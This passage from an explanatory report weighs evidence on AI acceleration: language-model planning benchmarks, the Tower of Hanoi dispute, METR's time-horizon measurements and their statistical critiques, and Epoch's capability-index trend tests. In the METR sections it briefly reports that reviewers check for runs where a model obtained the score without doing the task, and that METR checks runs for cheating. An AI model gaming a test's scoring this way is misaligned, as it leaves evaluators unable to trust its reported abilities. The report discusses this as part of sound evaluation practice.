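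Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools. Its prompt contained the PDDL description, two worked examples from other types of task and a list of common mistakes. The test compared the models with three classical planners, which are programs that search for a plan systematically. Two of these planners had won their divisions of the 2023 competition. Each planner had one processor core, 8 GiB of memory and 30 minutes per task. A standard validation program checked every plan from a language model.

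| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

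With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro was roughly level with the best planners. It came first, but by only 11 tasks out of 360, and a fresh set of tasks could reverse that. The lead came from two of the eight task types, both of which involve a lot of repetition, which suits language models. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies and all 45 about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23 and 30. On the other six types combined, Gemini solved 156 tasks and the three planners solved 158, 171 and 181. Gemini was furthest behind at coordinating planetary rovers, where it solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34.

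The results with random names are stronger evidence against the old argument. GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed tasks, as Kambhampati's account would predict, and GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer than before. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the original task type, such as Sokoban, from the structure of the rules. But it solved seven fewer tasks both on the four types it never identified (down from 141 to 134) and on the four it did (down from 104 to 97). If remembered examples explained its score, it should have done much worse on the types it didn't recognise.

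Part of this success came from simple methods. In the block puzzles, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the towers from scratch, which gives a valid plan but often a needlessly long one. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one. They also need far less computing power. They typically solve a task within seconds on a single core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

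### Tests that models found harder

Classical tasks list every action in advance, and every action works as described. Neither is true in *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which is not by the makers of PlanBench. It has 327 retail tasks, such as finding a fact about an order. A model must search among 1,665 software tools for the ones it needs, and even the shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77% correct, and GPT-5.4 scored 52%.

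Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the useful tools with broken or misleading ones, always leaving at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's score fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11% when that route was the longest. Tools that silently returned wrong values did more harm than tools that reported an error. In most of GPT-5.4's failures under normal conditions, the model made some progress, then made a mistake and never recovered. When models picked a useless tool, they had usually already found a useful one. Telling them to keep trying typically raised scores by less than five percentage points.

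This matters for the acceleration argument because finding another route after a failed step should let a planner finish longer tasks. However, the test limited models to 8,192 tokens at a time (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), which may have held back models that reason at length.

Ordinary planning problems with many interlocking requirements also remain difficult. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 467 such problems, including staff rotas, travel routes and emergency response. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, satisfied 92% of the individual requirements but produced a completely correct plan only 63% of the time. Occasional errors on individual requirements can produce a gap this large. For example, a model that has a 92% chance of meeting each of six independent requirements will meet all six about 61% of the time. Roughly two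 thirds of GPT-5.4's failures came from wrong calculations or assignments, and only 15% from overlooking a requirement.

Grading errors add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly rejected just 2% of correct items, it would fail about 11% of perfect six-item plans. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-oss-120B as the judge, so some of the 37% shortfall may come from its grading errors.

*SokoBench* reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with one box, where the player only has to keep pushing in the right direction. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B still became unreliable once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues mainly blame counting, since a model that miscounts the corridor's length by one square gives the wrong number of moves, but they also suggest a fundamental limit on planning ahead. La Malfa and colleagues retested the longest corridors, at 90 to 100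 squares, and found success rates of 34% for GPT-5, 76% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since some models solve most of these corridors, the limit does not apply to language models in general.

A paper's date can therefore be a poor guide to what its results show about current AI. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published in October 2026 but tested only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models, chosen because they are not reasoning models. These recognised only 9% of impossible goals as impossible. Giving up on a hopeless goal is important in research, so the finding would be serious if it held for current models, but the experiment can't show whether it does. By December 2026, stronger models had also overtaken GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the scores on the harder tests are a lower bound on what AI can now do.

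### The dispute over long puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple, started an argument about what it means when a model fails a long puzzle. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

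The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, began to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves. As puzzles approached the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, welcomed the results as support for Kambhampati's criticism.

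Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the experiment. One of Lawsen's objections, about another puzzle that involved ferrying pairs of people across a river, is plainly right. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted those cases as failures.

Lawsen also argued that models run out of space to write the answer, or stop early because they expect to run out. A move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before the real limit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. It still had trouble at around eight disks, so the length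 of the answer does not fully explain the failures.

Small execution errors explain more. A model that makes each move correctly 99.73% of the time has an even chance of finishing the eight-disk puzzle.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 84% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |

The model is equally skilled in every row, yet its results look like a collapse. Slips would also explain why supplying the method made no difference, since a model that already knew the method would gain nothing from it. But a constant rate of slips doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks when it got past move 100 with ten.

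A puzzle's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. After Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat but struggled with one that had five pairs and a three-person boat. The second puzzle is much shorter, but very few sequences of moves solve it.

Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it takes no new planning. But a competent programmer would also use a program to produce the 32,767 moves, and an AI agent that can run code could do the same. Tests that require writing out every move therefore underrate such agents.

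The strongest counterevidence to the Apple paper came from later models. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid elevator plan with 1,729 steps, which suggests that the early 2025 models did not fail after a few hundred moves because of a permanent inability to carry out long plans. Slips still matter in practice, because a slip at step 200 makes a plan fail just as bad reasoning would.

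### From planning scores to acceleration

Controlled tests largely refute the claim that language models can't plan, which removes one reason to think a sudden acceleration is impossible. They are much weaker evidence that one is coming. In every test here, someone other than the model chose the goal and decided what would count as reaching it. Researchers have to do both themselves, and they often can't list the possible actions or predict their effects. A system could therefore solve all 360 competition tasks and still be unable to work out which experiment to run.

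Training may widen that gap. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning on 300 of their planning problems, and its rate of fully correct plans on a separate travel-planning test rose from 29% to 47%. They favoured problems with one definite best answer. Training on these problems also raised the model's average score for following complex instructions by seven points, while a comparable set with looser answers raised it by less than one. If that pattern holds more widely, planning will improve fastest where the goals are already clear.

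The scores also don't show a change of pace. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, solved 20 competition tasks, and GPT-5, released that August, solved 205. Most of the increase probably comes from GPT-5 being a reasoning model, which GPT-4.1 was not. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models with o1 the year before, so the increase may be a one-off jump rather than a lasting faster pace.

Google's results on the same tasks suggest the opposite, that progress is slowing, but this conclusion is no safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 233 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 245. The releases were not evenly spaced, and the tasks left unsolved are the hardest. Scores must also level off as they approach the maximum of 360, however quickly the models improve. Measuring the length of task that a model can finish avoids this ceiling as long as researchers can find longer tasks.

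## Measuring how long a task AI can finish

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI 2027 team, known for its scenario of runaway AI progress, called METR's time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. People who share METR's chart often say or imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

A model with an eight-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model typically finishes these tasks several times faster than the person would.

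### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from one-second decisions to projects of about 30 hours.

| Time a skilled person needs | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
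| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a tool for testing stock trades, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

METR pays outside professionals to attempt all but the shortest tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and earn bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours instead of five.

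Each model then attempts every task several times (eight in the original paper, six now), using software that lets it run commands and see the results. A program scores the answers, and reviewers look for runs in which the model got the score without doing the task. Each run counts as either a success or a failure, with no partial credit.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model. It gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

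p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, and s is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Fitting the curve means finding the h and s that best match the model's successes and failures.

A model with an eight-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling would have these chances:

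| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is eight hours halved 2.3 times, or about 1.6 hours. This slope is realistic because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

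At 99% reliability, the example model's horizon would be less than two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

Random slips do not fully explain the failures. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but the measured ratio is about a fifth. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so another attempt would often make no difference.

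### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues plotted horizons against release dates and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days) from 2019 to early 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 171 to 249 days.

Better recovery from mistakes was part of the reason. The researchers read a sample of failed runs and found that in 12 of 31 failures, an early version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did so in only 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, and it made unworkable plans about as often as GPT-4 did (six cases compared with four). Because o1's failures came on harder tasks, the counts are not a direct comparison of planning skill.

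A doubling time needs only two dated points:

doubling time = time elapsed / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, according to Kinniment and colleagues, they reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

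The formula above uses only two models, so its answer depends on which two are picked. In METR's January 2026 figures, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has one of 320 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 151 days. Starting instead from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored almost the same at 3.6 minutes, shortens the doubling time to 116 days. A fit to all the points can give a different answer because it finds the straight line closest to the logarithms of every model's horizon. METR's fit to its models since 2023 gives 131 days.

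Those figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14.

| Set of tasks | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3-fold |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
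| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days mainly because METR changed the tasks. On the new set, the two GPT-4 versions scored 35% and 57% lower than before and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Someone who compared only the two doubling times could have mistaken this change for an acceleration in AI.

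Growth also looks faster when measured from a later starting date. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A real acceleration would produce this pattern, but so could noise, because short periods contain few models. Kwa and colleagues had already found a doubling time of about three months using only models from 2024, and they considered such estimates too fragile to extrapolate. A statistical test for a break is needed to decide whether the trend changed.

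A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year, the same rate that the LessWrong post *METR time horizons* estimated in early 2026. This is slower growth than the 89-day doubling time in the table, but the tasks differ, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown. The published doubling times show no sign that growth in horizons sped up again during 2026.

### Tests that need judgment

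Time-horizon estimates rely on tasks whose answers a program can mark. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually do at least as well on METR's coding and optimisation tasks as the skilled people who tried them. METR's November update also included work that needs human graders, and models did worse on it.

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results can be true if work can clear the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to use. Models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers need a similar skill to choose between explanations before an experiment has settled the matter.

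METR found a similar weakness when it tested Claude models before their release. On an open-ended research task in June, Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise (METR, 2026). In September, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 on open-ended research, conceptual arguments and a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

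METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on its speedrun results and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

Judgment has no trend line comparable to the one for software. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar within a year is real progress, but two verdicts are too few to tell whether it is steady or accelerating. Matt Putz, one of the researchers on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

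### How precise is a horizon?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), drops that assumption. It uses results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty, then estimates from those results how difficulty rises with human time.

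Difficulty was nearly flat for task lengths between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The corrected curves better predicted success on tasks held out of the fitting. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest models.

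Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They plotted their estimates of the models' ability without converting them into human time, and the rescaled plot nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's trend line therefore seems to reflect a real change in ability, even where its units are misleading.

Their finding makes a sudden acceleration harder to detect, because nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond the 30-hour limit of the tasks they studied. If there is another flat stretch there, a small gain in ability could multiply the horizon several times, and the chart would show a leap even though AI was improving at its usual pace. A steep stretch would hide a real acceleration.

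Errors in the human times are another source of uncertainty. METR's analysis treats these times as exact and leaves out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran it with more realistic assumptions:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.
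- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

With that last error, a measured horizon of eight hours could mean a true horizon anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because multiplying every task's length by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

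An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have had its strongest people attempt the hardest tasks. If the people who timed the one-hour tasks would have needed 16 hours for the "eight-hour" ones, models have gained one more doubling than the chart shows, so the true pace is faster. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

The intervals are also wide enough to hide differences between models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the confidence intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was plainly more capable. In version 1.1, GPT-5's interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 170 to 729. The critic accepts that the trend is visible over several years, but says it is not visible over shorter periods.

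Kwa and colleagues partly answer this objection. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so much of the error is shared and cancels out when models are compared. They are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. For the same reason, two models may be distinguishable even if their intervals overlap. The objection is still strong for periods of a few months, when one or two models can determine the apparent trend.

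A developer could also lengthen a model's horizon without making it generally better. *How to game the METR plot* found that the original set had very few tasks that take a few hours, and that many of those were cybersecurity contests, so training on such contests could raise the score. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which makes it harder to train on the exact tasks but does not prevent training on similar ones. Version 1.1 added more tasks, so a few contests should affect the score less.

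### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Many critics object that METR's tasks differ too much from real jobs, and METR largely agrees. The tasks come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, and require little knowledge of a wider project. In real jobs, workers often have to find out what their colleagues want or notice that the original request was a mistake.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They scored each of their longer tasks by counting how many of 16 "messy" features it had, including unfamiliar situations, limited resources and real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

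Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. If that pattern continued, a research paper would have a success rate at least 47 percentage points lower than an average METR task of the same length. This is a rough extrapolation, because the study had no tasks that messy. But success rates did not improve more slowly on messier tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, they rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both the messier and the tidier half.

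A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. When METR timed people on real problems in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of 1 hour 40 minutes to 6 hours. AI performance on these problems was in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

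Newer models also fall short on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff needed to do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. The tasks come from a single research organisation, but they are much closer to a job than coding problems are.

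METR says on its own page that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job with an eight-hour day, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In later work, METR found that AI performed substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of using automatic checks. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

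In some fields, the time a task takes a person may not be a good measure of how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time predicted AI success poorly on video tasks, and a later study by other researchers that found the same on a broad range of economically relevant work. A chart of time horizons cannot show what share of jobs AI could take over.

### The cost of longer tasks

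The people in the original study spent 2,529 hours on their attempts. Excluding the very short tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so nearly half gave no usable completion time.

Timing people on longer tasks takes much more work. If METR added 30 tasks of 27 hours each and had four people attempt each one, that would take 3,240 hours of skilled work, more than the whole original study. If half the attempts failed again, each task's length would be estimated from about two successful attempts.

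METR has therefore relied on estimates for many of its long tasks. In version 1.1, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The larger task set still helped, lowering the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon. But METR calculates this interval by randomly resampling tasks and runs, so it doesn't account for errors in the estimated task lengths.

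Models soon caught up with the longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed to build harder ones. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the chart might soon be obsolete. By May, METR was labelling measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

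In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. A fitted curve gives a good estimate of the 50% point only if there are enough tasks on both sides of it. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its fitted horizon depends heavily on the few it fails and on METR's guesses about how long those tasks would take a person.

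The November update added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates. The 27-hour figure therefore probably depends more on judgment than the one-hour figure from 2025. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to test each model, partly to repair broken runs and check for cheating. If horizons double every 3.6 months and a new set of tasks takes half a year to build, models will be able to finish tasks more than three times as long by the time the set is ready.

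### What a doubling means

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claiming AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability has that property, which is a deeper problem with using any of the numbers above to judge the speed of AI progress.

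In the earlier example, when the model's horizon doubles from 8 to 16 hours, its success rate on eight-hour tasks rises from 50% to 65%. A doubled horizon and a 15-percentage-point gain are both accurate descriptions of the same change. Exponential growth in horizons therefore does not mean that usefulness, or the speed of AI research, is growing exponentially.

The horizon is still a good way to compare current AI progress with past progress. The evidence strongly supports the finding that the length of checkable software tasks AI can finish has grown rapidly since 2023, doubling roughly every three to five months. Reanalyses of the human times and the shape of the curve have not overturned this. The evidence for a horizon of exactly 27 hours is much weaker, because the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

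An error in the estimated length of the time horizon may matter less for forecasts than it seems. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, overestimating it tenfold makes every milestone appear a year too early. Naam calculates that 80% horizons on real work at OpenAI are 33 times shorter than METR-based estimates. That gap would mean a delay of about 18 months if horizons on real work doubled just as quickly, but Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly.

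## Statistical tests for a break in the trend

METR's shortening doubling times may reflect a trend break, a date after which the data follow a different line. Testing for a break requires a long run of scores on one scale. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough, because models often go from failing most of it to passing most of it within a year or two. Researchers get a longer run by combining many benchmarks into a capability index.

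### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. Each model gets an ability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α (alpha). The predicted score is:

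score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. With a slope of 2, those models score 88% and 98%. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape but uses task length instead of difficulty.

A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This can put two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 27% on one benchmark and model B scores 73%. On a harder benchmark, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is two units above A and C is two units above B, so C is four units above A. Ho and colleagues needed many such indirect comparisons because their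 1,324 scores covered only about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks.

The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and GPT-5's ability on that scale is 2.65. On Epoch's public scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

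A single number also hides differences between skills. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI and led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The index can therefore rise without an equal gain in the skills that would speed up AI research.

On this curve, a score of 100% would require infinite ability. One remedy is to count it as slightly less. With a slope of 1, counting it as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and counting it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Epoch switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026, and Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that its estimates of uncertainty are better justified. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results still depend on how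 Epoch handles perfect scores.

### Which curve predicts later scores best?

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each. In the table, y is the score, t is years since the first model, and the other letters are constants.

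| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | No change of pace |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Bent line | Straight, with at most one bend | At most one change of pace |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
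| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rising pace, with p setting how it rises |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | A singularity at date t₀ |

Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizons first, so for that measure a straight line already means exponential growth.

A curve with more constants can usually fit existing data more closely, but a closer fit is little evidence that the curve describes the future. Epoch therefore judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earliest AI models, measured its error over the next six months, added one more model and repeated the process. Epoch's main conclusions stayed the same when it prepared the data in different ways, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

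Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of an acceleration. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On ECI, Epoch AI puts the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. This pattern matches the one-off jump followed by a lasting faster pace in the earlier table of invented numbers. If the pace had been compounding, one of the steepening curves would have predicted better.

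But the evidence against compounding is weak. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight. The importance of reasoning models was clear by April 2026, but a forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known to give them a separate line.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, showing no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break.

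Trend fits that allow one change in slope place it in spring 2024. Epoch AI estimated that ECI rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Ho and colleagues also found a break that spring, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. This is earlier than one would expect if reasoning models caused the change, because OpenAI didn't release its first ones until that September.

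The jump could explain the early date. A bent line has no gaps, so it can only reach the higher level by turning upwards before the jump. The slopes are 6 and 14 points a year, a difference of 8, so a jump of 3.3 points in September would move the bend back by 3.3/8 of a year, or about five months, to April. The fitted date is therefore poor evidence that something other than reasoning models started the acceleration.

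### Successive S-curves

New technologies often improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. A graph of this is an S-curve, and its early part looks exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that S-curves fit METR's time horizons at least as well as exponential growth does.

Ge and colleagues first fitted one S-curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's original data, the latest from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so growth had apparently begun to slow by then. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. It favours the S-curve because METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons.

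This S-curve had already failed as a forecast by the time the paper came out. This kind of S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling. GPT-5 was released two months after the steepest point with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling had to be under five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours (719 minutes). METR had changed its tasks by then, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the change raised Opus 4.6's horizon by the same proportion, its horizon on the old tasks would still be more than seven hours.

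Their main model is harder to dismiss because it multiplies two S-curves:

horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

The constants that set the size of each part are left out here. Base ability comes from larger models and more data, and only reasoning models have the second part, reasoning ability. In the fit, base ability grew fastest in November 2024, just after reasoning models arrived, and reasoning ability was projected to grow fastest in June 2026. Overall growth could look exponential throughout because growth in reasoning ability sped up as growth in base ability slowed. The forecast stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, then levelled off while METR's kept rising.

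Later data contradict the plateau forecast by the S-curve. METR's original trend, with the horizon doubling every seven months from about an hour in March 2025, would have reached roughly seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours that month. Even if the true figure were half that, it would be almost twice the METR projection, and the S-curve forecast was lower than that projection.

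A theorem in the paper also fits the record badly. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves, each starting at a different time, first grows exponentially and eventually levels off. In this simplified model, the percentage growth rate can only fall, because each technology stops contributing as it matures. METR's doubling times have become shorter, so the percentage rate has risen. The fitted model avoids this conflict by adding reasoning ability partway through.

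The broader idea could still be right, since another technique may have started a new S-curve in 2026. But then the hypothesis doesn't predict a plateau at any particular date. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which a curve fitted to past horizons can't show.

### How long a break takes to show

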